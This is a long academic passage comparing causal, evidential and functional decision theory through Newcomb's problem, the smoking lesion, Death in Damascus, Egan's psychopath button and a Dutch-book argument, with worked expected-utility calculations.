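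One-boxers are unmoved because they think the relevant comparison is between people who take one box and people who take both. Lewis considered the exchange a standoff in which each side could consistently keep its view. In *Richness and rationality*, Bales (2018) reaches much the same conclusion and argues that a newer version of the objection, by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, doesn't settle the dispute.

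Causalists can agree that it pays to be the kind of person who takes one box. If an agent learns today that a predictor will examine her tomorrow, CDT can recommend that she train herself to take one box, because the training can still affect the prediction. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, CDT recommends taking both, even if her training was so effective that she will take only one.

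## The smoking lesion: writing causal expectations as conditional probabilities

Some philosophers have tried to make CDT's values obey the law of total expectation by rewriting them as expectations conditional on more than the act alone. Their usual example, the smoking lesion problem, goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. According to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern 2016), Fisher considered, but did not endorse, the hypothesis that smoking does not cause lung cancer and that people's genes cause both. The hypothesis is false, but the problem is about what an agent should do if she knows that something like it is true.

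Suppose one person in five has a lesion. People with the lesion have a 0.8 chance of smoking and a 0.9 chance of getting cancer. People without it have a 0.2 chance of smoking and a 0.05 chance of getting cancer. Smoking is harmless. The agent values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100. She knows all this, but not whether she has the lesion.

Out of 100 people, 20 have the lesion, and 16 of them smoke. Of the 80 without it, 16 also smoke. Half of all smokers therefore have the lesion, but only 4 of the 68 abstainers do. The probability of cancer is therefore 0.475 given smoking and 0.1 given abstaining. CDT uses the overall probability of cancer, 0.22, for both acts.

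| | Probability of the lesion | Probability of cancer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, by EDT | 0.5 | 0.475 | 10 − 47.5 = −37.5 |
| Abstaining, by EDT | 0.06 | 0.1 | −10 |
| Smoking, by CDT | 0.2 | 0.22 | 10 − 22 = −12 |
| Abstaining, by CDT | 0.2 | 0.22 | −22 |

EDT recommends that the agent give up a harmless pleasure because abstaining would be good news about her genes. CDT recommends smoking. FDT does too, because changing the output of her decision procedure would not change her genes.

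If her credence that she will smoke is 0.32, the rate in the population, both pairs of values pass the averaging test, because each averages −18.8, her overall expectation. As in Newcomb's problem, CDT passes only because the pleasure of smoking is the same in every state. Suppose instead that the lesion also spoils the taste of tobacco, so only people without the lesion enjoy smoking. CDT then values smoking at −14 and abstaining at −22. These average −19.44, but her overall expectation is −20.4.

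### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly causes. The graph for this case is

smoking ← lesion → cancer

Graphs constrain probabilities through the *causal Markov condition*. Once we know the direct causes of a variable, nothing else tells us any more about it, except its own effects. Here, smoking must be irrelevant to cancer among people with the lesion, and also among people without it. That lets us split the probability of any combination of the three variables into separate terms:

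P(lesion, smoking, cancer) = P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(smoke) for an outside intervention that makes the agent smoke. To calculate its effects, we first delete every arrow that points into smoking. In the formula, this means replacing the middle term with 1 for smoking and 0 for abstaining. We leave the other terms alone and add up the cases with and without the lesion:

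P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

If smoking did cause cancer, the graph would have an arrow from smoking to cancer, and the last term would be P(cancer | lesion, smoking). The operation would leave that term in place, so the harm would still count. The operation keeps an act's effects but discards the evidence the act gives about its causes. Randomised trials work the same way. If researchers tossed a coin to decide who smoked, a participant's smoking would be no evidence about her genes.

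The result is a proper probability function, and the sum is Lewis's formula with "lesion" and "no lesion" as the hypotheses. Despite the vertical bar, the result is not yet a conditional probability, because in the original model do(smoke) is an operation on the graph, not an event whose probability we could put into the ratio formula.

### Making the intervention an event

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), propose to supply that event. They argue that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring it about. We add a variable to the graph with three values: the agent intervenes to smoke, she intervenes to abstain, or she does not intervene. Its only connection to the graph is an arrow into smoking. If she does not intervene, the lesion influences smoking as before, but if she does, the intervention alone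 determines whether she smokes.

Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 50 intervene to smoke, 50 intervene to abstain and 900 do neither. Intervening is independent of the lesion, so 10 of the 50 who intervene to smoke have it. On average, 9 of those 10 and 2 of the other 40 get cancer, a rate of 0.22. Among the 288 people who smoke without intervening, half have the lesion and the cancer rate is 0.475. Among all 338 smokers it is about 0.44. All three rates are ordinary conditional probabilities, and an agent who uses EDT's formula but conditions on "I smoke, and I intervene to smoke" gets −12, the same value as CDT.

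In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), Hitchcock extends the proposal to stranger cases with crystal balls and time travellers. In *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber argues more generally that in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities, which are conditional probabilities.

If the agent is certain that she will intervene, either to smoke or to abstain, she will also pass the averaging test whatever the payoffs are. The gap in that test came from the correlation between acts and hypotheses, and interventions don't correlate with the lesion. In the version where the lesion spoils the taste, the causal values still average −19.44, but this now equals her overall expectation because she no longer thinks that smokers like her are especially likely to have the lesion. The reformulation therefore closes the gap by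 changing what she believes about herself while leaving CDT's values unchanged.

If an agent is certain that she will not intervene, her credence in intervening to smoke is zero, so the ratio formula leaves probabilities conditional on that intervention undefined. The statistician Philip Dawid avoids this problem in his causal models, where a similar variable, the regime indicator, records whether the data come from passive observation or from an intervention. He gives the indicator no probability distribution and takes the probabilities within each regime as basic. This works well for statistics. But without probabilities for the regimes, the agent has no weights for averaging over them, so the law of total expectation no longer connects the values of the interventions to what she expects overall.

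### Is a deliberate choice an intervention?

The technical sense of "intervention" is stricter than the everyday one, in which someone who makes up her own mind to smoke has intervened in her life. As Stern explains, the agent must believe that some causes of her act lie outside the model and are independent of the other variables in it, and that the intention she forms by deliberating is one of those causes. If the lesion works by shaping that intention, her choice isn't an intervention.

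*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* gives two reasons to doubt that decision theory should depend on interventions. First, there may be none to condition on. Suppose that, in a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's dispositions fully determine her choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because it sees those dispositions imperfectly. Then nothing independent of her dispositions can change her choice, yet she still has to choose, as a robot would. Second, there may be interventions that she doesn't control. If random electrical fluctuations in her muscles occasionally made her take one box, they would meet the technical definition of an intervention, but it would be absurd for her to decide by asking what to expect if one occurred.

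Stern accepts that some agents cannot regard themselves as intervening, and concludes that they should follow EDT. In one of his examples, the agent faces a predictor who is right in every possible case, so the choice cannot have an independent cause. In another, the predictor is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. He recommends taking one box in both cases. Causalists will find this hard to accept, because the money is in the box or not regardless of what explains the predictor's errors.

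An agent may also be unsure whether she is intervening. Stern first considers a rule that averages the CDT and EDT values, weighted by her credence that she is intervening and her credence that she is not. Under this rule, with the 95% predictor, she should take both boxes only if her credence that she is intervening exceeds 899/900. With the 99% predictor of the previous section, the threshold rises to 979/980. It is lower in the smoking case, where EDT favours abstaining by 27.5 and CDT favours smoking by 10. She should smoke if her credence exceeds 27.5/37.5, or about 0.73.

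Stern rejects this rule because there is more than one way to fail to intervene. In his example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Yellowish skin correlates with fatigue, through iron deficiency, and with being unpopular at school, through an obsession with Halloween. She can reasonably suspect that the obsession is shaping her intention, but she knows that iron deficiency isn't. The averaging rule counts both correlations against the costume. Under Stern's final rule, the agent evaluates the *intention* to act and allows only for the ways she thinks other variables might be causing that intention. This handles Moriah's case sensibly, but it is no longer a way of writing down CDT, because it lets some non-causal correlations guide the choice.

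### A predictor who foresees interventions

The reformulation favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor relies on the agent's past behaviour and her intervention is independent of that behaviour. Conditioning on an intervention to take one box leaves her credence that the million is there at 0.5, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

Now suppose the predictor is also right about 99% of people who intervene. The probability of the million is then 0.99 conditional on an intervention to take one box, and 0.01 conditional on an intervention to take both. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as in EDT, so an agent who conditions on these interventions takes one box.

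A defender could say that a choice the predictor can foresee is not a real intervention, since interventions must be independent of everything they don't cause. This follows from the definition, and Stern takes a similar line when the predictor's record covers the particular agent who is choosing. But then the agent has no intervention to condition on, and the formula gives no answer in the problem CDT's defenders most wanted it for. One could instead use Pearl's operation to cut the links between the choice and its causes in the graph. This still favours taking two boxes, as does Lewis's formula, because neither requires the choice to be independent of the prediction. The advice to take both boxes comes from holding their contents fixed, and ordinary conditioning gives the same advice only when the contents are already independent of the agent's choice according to her credences.

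### When the agent is unsure of the chances

Even a genuine intervention can be unwanted evidence about outcomes it doesn't cause. Stern noticed this problem, and *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* works through an example, adapted here to smoking. The agent is certain that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that her intervention is independent of the lesion, but she is unsure of the chances. On one hypothesis, the chance that she intervenes to smoke and the chance that she gets cancer are both 0.9. On the other, both are 0.1. She has credence 0.5 in each hypothesis, and she will intervene either to smoke or not to smoke.

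Her credence in cancer is 0.5. If she intervenes to smoke, that is evidence for the first hypothesis, and her credence in it rises to 0.9. Her credence in cancer becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Her credence in cancer is 0.82 conditional on intervening to smoke and 0.18 conditional on intervening to abstain. If she conditions on interventions, the expected value of smoking is therefore 10 − 82 = −72 and that of abstaining is −18, so abstaining comes out better even though she is sure that smoking is harmless. If she instead holds her credences in the hypotheses fixed, the values are −40 and −50, and she should smoke. The results differ because the intervention and cancer can be correlated in her credences, which mix several hypotheses about the chances, even though the two are independent according to each hypothesis.

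Stern's remedy is to return to Lewis's formula, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses and interventions as the acts. *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* agrees, and points out that the intervention variable then has no work left to do. Once the hypotheses fix the contents of Newcomb's opaque box, conditioning on the plain act within each of them already recommends two-boxing. In the original smoking case, one can likewise condition on plain smoking within "lesion" and within "no lesion":

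0.2 × (10 − 90) + 0.8 × (10 − 5) = −12

So a satisfactory version of CDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities, but only within each hypothesis, and the weights on the hypotheses still don't depend on the act.

### The tickle defence

Evidentialists have tried to reach the same verdict without appealing to interventions. A lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and the agent can notice whether she has this urge, or "tickle". Ellery Eells developed this reply, the "tickle defence", in a 1982 book. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains it with a graph in which the tickle lies on the path from the gene to smoking. Conditioning on the tickle blocks the path, so smoking gives no further evidence about cancer.

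Suppose 90% of people with the lesion feel the urge, and 10% of people without it do. Of those who feel the urge, 87.5% smoke, and of those who don't, 12.5% do. These figures reproduce the original smoking rates of 0.8 with the lesion and 0.2 without it. An agent who notices the urge should raise her credence in the lesion to about 0.69 and her credence in cancer to about 0.64. She has this bad news before she decides whether to smoke. EDT then values smoking at −53.8 and abstaining at −63.8. If she notices that she has no urge, the values are 2.7 and −7.3. EDT favours smoking by 10 in both cases, just as CDT does.

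The defence works only if the urge accounts for the whole correlation. With slightly different figures, among people who feel the urge, 90% of those with the lesion smoke, compared with 80% of those without it. The lesion might, for example, weaken resolve in a way the agent can't notice. Her credence in cancer is then 0.66 given that she smokes and 0.5 given that she abstains. Under EDT, smoking has a value of −55.9 and abstaining has a value of −50, so EDT again recommends abstaining.

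Eells was an evidentialist who recommended two-boxing, so he wanted the defence to cover Newcomb's problem too. For that, the agent must know everything about herself that connects her choice with the prediction. A predictor with a brain scanner might well know more about her than she can learn by introspection. If it does, her choice remains evidence about what is in the opaque box even after she accounts for all her beliefs and desires.

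Vassend objects more broadly that sophisticated versions of EDT avoid misleading correlations by conditioning on the variables responsible for them, which from a causalist's point of view amounts to imitating CDT. He adds that if evidentialists may justify their conditional probabilities however they like, the difference between the theories vanishes. This seems a little unfair to Eells, whose agent doesn't need a causal graph to pick out variables, because she conditions on what she knows about herself, as any evidentialist should. The charge is more convincing when an agent doesn't know the relevant fact and has to work out which correlations to discount. Vassend also argues that the strategy fails in some cases that are unlike Newcomb's problem and in which an act that won't influence the desired outcome is clearly best.

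### Sjölander's personal decision theory

The approaches so far take the agent's probabilities as given and ask how to use them. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, thinks that the debate has been vague about what those probabilities describe and about what it means for one theory to outperform another. He starts from structural equations, which specify how each variable gets its value:

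lesion := f₁(e₁)

smoking := f₂(lesion, e₂)

cancer := f₃(lesion, smoking, e₃)

utility := f₄(smoking, cancer, e₄)

The symbol := means that the right-hand side causes the left. Each e stands for all the influences on its variable that the model leaves out. The e's must be independent of one another, so the model has to include any common cause. The functions can take any form, and the model allows smoking to cause cancer in some people. An *agent* is a set of values, one for each e, and a population is a probability distribution over such sets. To find what would happen if an agent smoked, we delete the second equation, set smoking to "yes" and leave everything else unchanged.

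Write U(a) for the utility that would result from setting the act to a. The average of U(a) over the population is an objective fact, and so is the average utility of the people who actually do a. An agent may be wrong about either, so Sjölander adds a variable M for her subjective model of the population and a variable D for the decision theory she follows. Three theories then differ in what they maximise:

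EDT: E(U | A = a; M), her estimate of the average utility of people who do a

CDT: E(U(a); M), her estimate of the average utility if everyone did a

Personal decision theory: E(U(a, e) | e; M), her estimate of her *own* utility if she did a

Sjölander thinks there is little point in separating causal from evidential utility at the personal level. An agent who does a gets the same utility whether an outside intervention or her own choice produced the act, so correct estimates of the two utilities would be equal. This is hard to read as ordinary conditioning, because a full set of e's already determines which act the agent performs. The other act has probability zero given e, so the ratio formula can't evaluate it, and the counterfactual U(a) is needed instead.

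To compare theories, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can get everyone to follow the same one, perhaps through education. The performance of theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility that would result. He makes two assumptions. Each theory's followers have correct estimates of the quantities their theory uses, and a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. He then proves three results:

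- Everyone who follows EDT performs the same act, and so does everyone who follows CDT.
- CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same act, including EDT.
- Personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory at all.

With the numbers used above, a population of CDT agents would all smoke and average −12, while a population of EDT agents would all abstain and average −22. The −10 that made abstaining look attractive was the average for people who already abstained, most of whom lacked the lesion, and having everyone abstain wouldn't change who has the lesion. Personal decision theory ties with CDT here because everyone gains 10 from smoking, but it does better when the best act differs from person to person. Suppose smoking were best for 60% of people and abstaining for 40%, with the right act worth 1 and the wrong one 0. CDT would have everyone smoke, for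 an average of 0.6, while personal decision theory would have each person take the right act, for an average of 1.

These theorems are less significant than they may seem. A correct personal estimate is certain knowledge of what would happen to oneself under each act, so it is unsurprising that people who have one do best. Personal decision theory also looks much like Lewis's CDT, whose dependency hypotheses were already about how things depend on the particular agent's acts. Sjölander suspects that some authors had the personal reading in mind too. An evidentialist could also object that the performance measure may favour CDT from the start, because it depends on what an intervention on people's decision theory would cause.

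In Newcomb's problem, though, the same measure can favour EDT. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. CDT and personal decision theory take both boxes, and EDT takes one if the predictor is accurate enough. A predictor who can detect the agent's decision theory, for example from her body language, will respond if a policy changes it. The theory then affects utility through the prediction as well as through the act, which violates the second assumption, so the optimality theorem no longer applies. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus the same probability if everyone follows EDT. A switch from EDT to CDT gains x and loses zΔ on average, so CDT does better exactly when

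Δ < x/z

With prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, EDT agents do better on average when Δ is above 0.001. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, Δ is zero and CDT agents average $1,000 more. If the predictor predicts that 99% of CDT agents and 1% of EDT agents will take both boxes, Δ is 0.98 and EDT agents average $979,000 more. A causalist can accept both figures, since they concern which theory to teach people before the prediction is made.

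A theory that recommends randomising might do better still. Suppose the agent takes both boxes with probability p, and the predictor expects two-boxing with probability q, which depends on p. If q rises slowly at first and then faster, the best p is where q rises x/z times as fast as p. For example, if q = p², the best policy is to take both boxes with probability 1/2,000, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

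## Death in Damascus: when leaning towards an act changes its expected value

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's confidence about her own choice changes the expected value CDT gives each act, but taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. In 1978 Gibbard and Harper described a case, based on an old story, in which that confidence also changes which act has the higher expected value. In the story, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death waiting there. Death explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

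To turn the story into a decision problem, suppose that Death wrote the name of a city in his appointment book some time ago, after predicting where a traveller would be. She dies if she is in that city tomorrow and survives if she is in the other. The prediction is right 90% of the time, whichever city she chooses. Survival is worth 10 to her and the journey to Aleppo costs 1. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, uses the same payoffs:

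| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Goes to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let p be the traveller's credence that she will go to Aleppo. Her credence that Death will be there is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Death's appointment is already in the book, so CDT uses this credence for both acts. The causal expectations are:

Staying: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

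Going: 9 − 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 8 − 8p

If she is 90% confident of staying, staying is worth 1.8 and going is worth 7.2. If she is 90% confident of going, staying is worth 8.2 and going is worth 0.8. Leaning towards either city gives her a reason to prefer the other. This is called decision instability, and with these payoffs Death only has to be right more than 55% of the time for it to occur.

The two expectations are equal when 1 + 8p = 8 − 8p, which gives p = 0.4375. At that point her credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45, and both acts have a causal expectation of 4.5. We can call this the resting point, because she has no reason to lean further either way.

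### The averaging test at the resting point

The traveller still believes that Death is 90% likely to find her wherever she goes. Her conditional expectation is therefore 0.1 × 10 = 1 for staying and 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 for going. Her overall expectation is

0.5625 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0 = 0.5625

CDT assigns both acts a value of 4.5, so their weighted average is also 4.5, and she fails the averaging test by a wide margin. Her overall credence in surviving is 0.1, but CDT evaluates staying as if her chance of survival were 0.45 and going as if it were 0.55.

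In Newcomb's problem she would pass, because the million adds the same amount to either choice. In Damascus, moving Death from Damascus to Aleppo makes staying better by 10 and going worse by 10. Ignoring the correlation between her choice and Death's location then makes a large difference. The average of the causal expectations exceeds her overall expectation by

0.8p(1 − p) × 20 = 16p(1 − p)

which is 3.9375 at the resting point. The first factor measures the correlation and the 20 comes from the payoffs.

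The gap disappears only if she is certain what she will do (p is 0 or 1). But if she is certain she will stay, CDT assigns 1 to staying and 8 to going, and if she is certain she will go, it assigns 0 to going and 9 to staying. A traveller who follows CDT, and knows that she does, therefore can't remain certain of either act. Her credences can satisfy every axiom of probability throughout, but they can't both fit her decision theory and pass the averaging test.

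### Ratifiability

An obvious first repair is to reject any act that the agent would want to abandon once she had decided on it. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, proposed such a rule to bring EDT closer to causalist verdicts. As Khan explains it, the agent should judge each act by how good she expects it to look as news after she has decided, rather than by how good it looks as news now. Causalists can apply the same rule to CDT, calling an act ratifiable if CDT still ranks it best once the agent is sure she will perform it.

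This works well in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act. In Damascus neither act is ratifiable, since a traveller who is sure of staying would gain 7 by switching and one who is sure of going would gain 9. If ratifiability is a strict requirement, it rules out both acts. Gibbard and Harper accepted that neither is ratifiable and thought that CDT was right to be unstable here. That may be a fair description of her predicament, but she still has to either stay or go.

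### Deliberation as repeated updating

Skyrms models deliberation as a process that changes the agent's credences. She raises her credence in whichever act currently has the higher expectation, at a rate proportional to its lead, and then recalculates. In Damascus, going leads by 7 − 16p, where p is her credence in going. If each round moves p by 1/32 of that lead, then starting from 0.1, p rises to about 0.27, then 0.35, then 0.40, halving its distance from the resting point of 0.4375 each time.

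The size of the steps matters. If each round moved p by 1/8 of the lead, then starting from 0.1, p would alternate between 0.1 and 0.775 for ever. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a more extreme agent, who becomes nearly certain that she will go to the other city each time she recalculates. She could deceive herself about where she is going, keep calculating until Death arrives, or give up after an arbitrary number of rounds. Otherwise she needs a source of randomness that lets her stay uncertain about her own choice.

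Joyce argues that the traveller should continue to the resting point. Aleppo currently looks better to her, which is evidence that she will go there and therefore that Death will be there. She loses nothing by using this evidence, and it bears on what her acts would cause, so she shouldn't act on a calculation that leaves it out. At the resting point she has used all of it. This requires her to take account of her evidence but doesn't change CDT's formula. A traveller who was 90% confident of staying while knowing that CDT recommended Aleppo would break no axiom of probability, but she would be ignoring what she knew about how she chooses.

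It is less clear what she should do once she reaches that point. On Skyrms's model, as Khan describes it, she can choose only between the two cities, so she remains undecided. Frank Arntzenius thinks deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, which here means going to Aleppo with probability 0.4375. Joyce thinks either city is permissible, because CDT ranks them equally on all her evidence. If she has a chance device, she can use it to pick between them.

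Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many cases of this kind, Arntzenius's proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities. He tentatively prefers Joyce's version. Death in Damascus gives some reason to be careful about how to value a mixed decision. Averaging the causal expectations of the two cities gives 4.5 whether or not Death can foresee the result of the device she uses to choose. The mixed decision is worth 4.5 if he can't, but only 0.5625 if he foresees the result as well as he foresees everything else.

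Some problems have more than one resting point. Suppose that Death is replaced by a benefactor, who waits in the predicted city with a gift worth 10. Now leaning towards a city makes it look better. A traveller whose credence in going to Aleppo starts above 0.5625 will settle on Aleppo, which is worth 8 once she is sure of going there. One who starts below that figure will settle on Damascus, which is worth 9. Both acts are ratifiable. Schwarz asks whether all such states are acceptable, or only those that deliberation could reach, or only the best by some measure, and he prefers the last option. His preference seems sensible, but it requires more than coherent credences, because a traveller who is sure of going to Aleppo already has credences that fit her choice, and CDT already ranks that choice best.

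### A coin that Death cannot predict

Suppose the traveller can let a coin choose the city for a fee of 1, and Death can't foresee how it will land. The coin gives her a 50% chance of surviving and sends her to Aleppo half the time, so it is worth 5 − 0.5 − 1 = 3.5. Without the coin, her expected payoff is 0.5625. But under CDT each city is worth 4.5 at the resting point, so she turns the coin down.

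*Functional Decision Theory* calls this behaviour "wildly irrational", and Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has raised a similar objection. The online article *death in damascus* reports a related complaint, that the agent at the resting point will pay $1 for a ticket that the article describes as paying $11 only if she survives.

*Dicing with death* replies that the objection neglects deliberation. Someone who rejects the coin and becomes more inclined to stay in Damascus gains evidence that Death is there, so she can't stop reasoning yet. This is a good reason not to trust a single calculation. But with these payoffs, further deliberation won't make her pay for the coin. Whatever she believes about Death's location, the coin is worth 4.5 minus the fee, while the causal expectations of the two cities always add up to 9, so the better city is worth at least 4.5.

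A causalist could reply that she doesn't need to buy a coin if she can break the tie unpredictably herself. But then Death can't be 90% accurate about people who break ties that way, so the case has changed. As long as she believes he is that accurate, the objection stands, and it depends on the same discrepancy that the averaging test detected.

### Egan's psychopath button

In 2007 Andy Egan published several proposed counterexamples to CDT. The best known is about a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly confident that he isn't a psychopath, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Most people think he shouldn't press it.

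Egan's example doesn't depend on exact figures, but some figures help to show how deliberation changes the value of pressing. Suppose that pressing is worth 10 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −40 if he is, and that not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 given that he presses and 0.1 given that he doesn't. If he begins almost sure that he won't press, pressing has a causal expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so CDT recommends it. If he becomes sure that he will press, its value falls to −35.

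Under CDT, pressing and not pressing are both worth 0 when Paul's credence that he will press is 0.125, which makes his credence that he is a psychopath 0.2. At this resting point, the expected value conditional on his pressing is still −35. Egan's case therefore remains an objection even after deliberation. CDT no longer requires Paul to press, but it still permits him to, and if people like him press one time in eight, nine out of ten of those who do will die.

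Joyce replies that CDT never told Paul to act on the first calculation, which favoured pressing, because Paul made it before considering what his inclination to press revealed about him. Schwarz likewise says that CDT should leave Paul undecided about what to do and unsure whether he is a psychopath. Joyce accepts that pressing is permissible at the resting point, where Paul thinks it only 20% likely that he is a psychopath and the benefit of pressing exactly offsets the danger. If we still feel that he mustn't press, we may be relying on how bad the news would be if he did, which causalists refuse to do in Newcomb's problem.

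In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. He favours EDT, so he can accept that conditional and reject CDT's verdicts on both. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* defends CDT on Egan's cases and concludes that it needs no modification.

The comparison is imperfect because a two-boxer who is sure of her choice still thinks it the best one, while a Paul who was sure of pressing would think it a terrible mistake. One could give weight to that difference without accepting EDT. Joyce's reply answers the charge that CDT recommends pressing, but many people who take both boxes will still find it hard to believe that pressing is permissible.

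### Grading acts by how much the agent would want to switch

David James Barnett has developed the later idea of graded ratifiability, which uses this difference. When no act is ratifiable, some may still be closer to being ratifiable than others. In a choice between two acts, we can suppose that the agent is sure of performing each one in turn and ask how much better the other would then look.

In Death in Damascus, the traveller would prefer switching by a margin of 7 if she were sure of staying and by 9 if she were sure of going, so she should stay. Paul would prefer switching by 5 if he were sure of not pressing and by 35 if he were sure of pressing, so he shouldn't press. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would prefer switching only if she were sure of taking one box, so she should take both. Many people find these three verdicts intuitive.

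The price is a new choice rule. Graded ratifiability recommends staying in Damascus even at the resting point, where plain CDT is indifferent. The agent's actual credence in each act plays no part in the comparison, because the rule considers only what she would think if she were certain. The repairs compare as follows:

| Repair | Advice at the resting point in Damascus | Does it change CDT's choice rule? |
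|---|---|---|
| Strict ratifiability | Neither city is acceptable | Yes, it excludes acts |
| Skyrms | Remain undecided | No, it changes the credences |
| Arntzenius | Go to Aleppo with probability 0.4375 | It adds mixed decisions |
| Joyce | Either city is permissible | No, but the agent must deliberate first |
| Graded ratifiability | Stay | Yes, it ranks acts by the wish to switch |

All these repairs keep causal dominance, the principle that an agent shouldn't choose an act if another would be better whatever the facts outside her control. A dominant act has the highest expected value under any credences, so deliberation leads to it and the agent never wants to switch away from it. The repairs therefore all still recommend two-boxing.

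Keeping dominance may not be a virtue, however. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, use counterexamples to argue that the principle is false. They still take both boxes, but on a different principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. *Cheating Death in Damascus* supports FDT with a case in which, it claims, the best act is causally dominated. If either argument succeeds, a satisfactory repair may have to give up more of CDT than the repairs in the table do.

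### What evidential and functional decision theory recommend

Under EDT, the traveller should stay, because staying has a conditional expectation of 1 and going has a conditional expectation of 0. She will probably die in either city, but staying spares her the journey. These expectations don't depend on how confident she is about what she will do, so no instability arises.

The verdict is less secure if she learns about herself as she deliberates. Simon Huttegger has combined Skyrms's model with the tickle defence, so that her choice tells her less and less about the prediction as she deliberates. Let x be her credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and y her credence that he is there given that she goes. EDT favours staying when 10x is greater than 9 − 10y, that is, when

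x + y > 0.9

At the start x is 0.1 and y is 0.9, so EDT favours staying. Self-knowledge then makes x and y equal. If both become 0.5, EDT still favours staying, but if both become 0.4, it favours Aleppo. In Newcomb's problem the shared value makes no difference, because taking both boxes is $1,000 better whenever the two credences are equal.

Khan proves a general result of this kind for problems with two acts and two states. How the agent gains self-knowledge matters in Death in Damascus but not in Newcomb's problem. Making EDT agree with Joyce's resting point would require some questionable assumptions.

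FDT also recommends staying if Death makes his prediction by modelling the traveller's decision procedure. If the procedure's output is "stay", Death is probably in Damascus, and if it is "go", he is probably in Aleppo. With the 90% predictor, staying therefore again has an expected value of 1 and going has an expected value of 0, while travellers who choose at the resting point average 0.5625. *Functional Decision Theory* uses a perfect predictor, with survival worth $1 million and a journey that costs $1,000. Its FDT agent accepts that she can't escape and keeps the $1,000, whereas a CDT agent at the resting point goes to Aleppo 49.95% of the time, spending the $1,000 and dying there.

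Gibbard and Harper said that any reason for thinking the man will go to Aleppo is a reason for thinking he would live longer in Damascus. *Functional Decision Theory* replies that this is true only if we imagine his decision changing while the prediction stays the same. The two sides disagree in the same way about Newcomb's problem, but the causalist's position is weaker here. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can still say that she made the better choice given what was in it, but a traveller whom Death has found would have lived longer in the other city, whichever one he chose.

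EDT and FDT would differ if Death based his prediction only on the travel habits of the woman's family, and those habits were also a guide to her own choice. EDT would still recommend staying, as long as her choice was evidence of where Death was. FDT would treat his location as independent of her decision procedure's output, much as it treats the lesion in the smoking case, so it would seem to be unstable in the same way as CDT.

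## A bet offered just before the choice: must causal and conditional expectations agree?

At the resting point, the traveller in Damascus thinks she has one chance in ten of surviving, but CDT evaluates each city as if she had about one chance in two. A bookmaker could profit from the difference. While she is choosing, he offers her a ticket that pays 10 if she survives. The ticket adds at least 4.5 to the causal expectation of either city, so she buys it for 4. Once she has chosen, she values the ticket at 1, because she thinks she will probably die. He buys it back for 2, so she has lost 2 whether or not Death finds her.

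Abram Demski proposed a Dutch book of this kind while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group that FDT came from. He later replaced it with a more careful one, in which the agent bets just before she chooses and can undo the bet while she is choosing. He intends the later version to apply whenever an act's causal and conditional expectations differ, even when the agent's choice is stable.

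### The bet in Newcomb's problem

With the 99% predictor and a credence of 0.5 in taking one box, the agent's causal expectation for that act is $500,000 and her conditional expectation is $990,000. Demski's bet pays nothing if she takes both boxes. If she takes one, it pays

(winnings − 500,000) / 100

So if she takes one box, she gains another $5,000 when the million is there and owes $5,000 when it isn't.

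Just before she chooses, the bookmaker offers her this bet for $200. Buying it won't affect what is in the box or (we assume) what she goes on to do, so even a causalist should price it using her ordinary credences. She thinks it 50% likely that she will take one box, and 99% likely that the million will be there if she does:

0.5 × (0.99 × 5,000 − 0.01 × 5,000) = 2,450

She buys the bet. Then, as she chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for $100. She now has four options, since she can take one box or both and can keep the bet or sell it. CDT uses a credence of 0.5 that the million is there for all four. If she keeps the bet and takes one box, she seems as likely to lose $5,000 on it as to win $5,000. If she takes both boxes, the bet is void.

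| Option | Causal expectation, ignoring the $200 already paid |
|---|---|
| One box, keep the bet | 500,000 |
| One box, sell the bet | 500,100 |
| Both boxes, keep the bet | 501,000 |
| Both boxes, sell the bet | 501,100 |

Selling adds $100 whichever boxes she takes. She bought the bet for $200 and sold it for $100, so she is $100 worse off than if she had made neither trade. An EDT agent who took one box would have no reason to sell, because she would still value the bet at $4,900.

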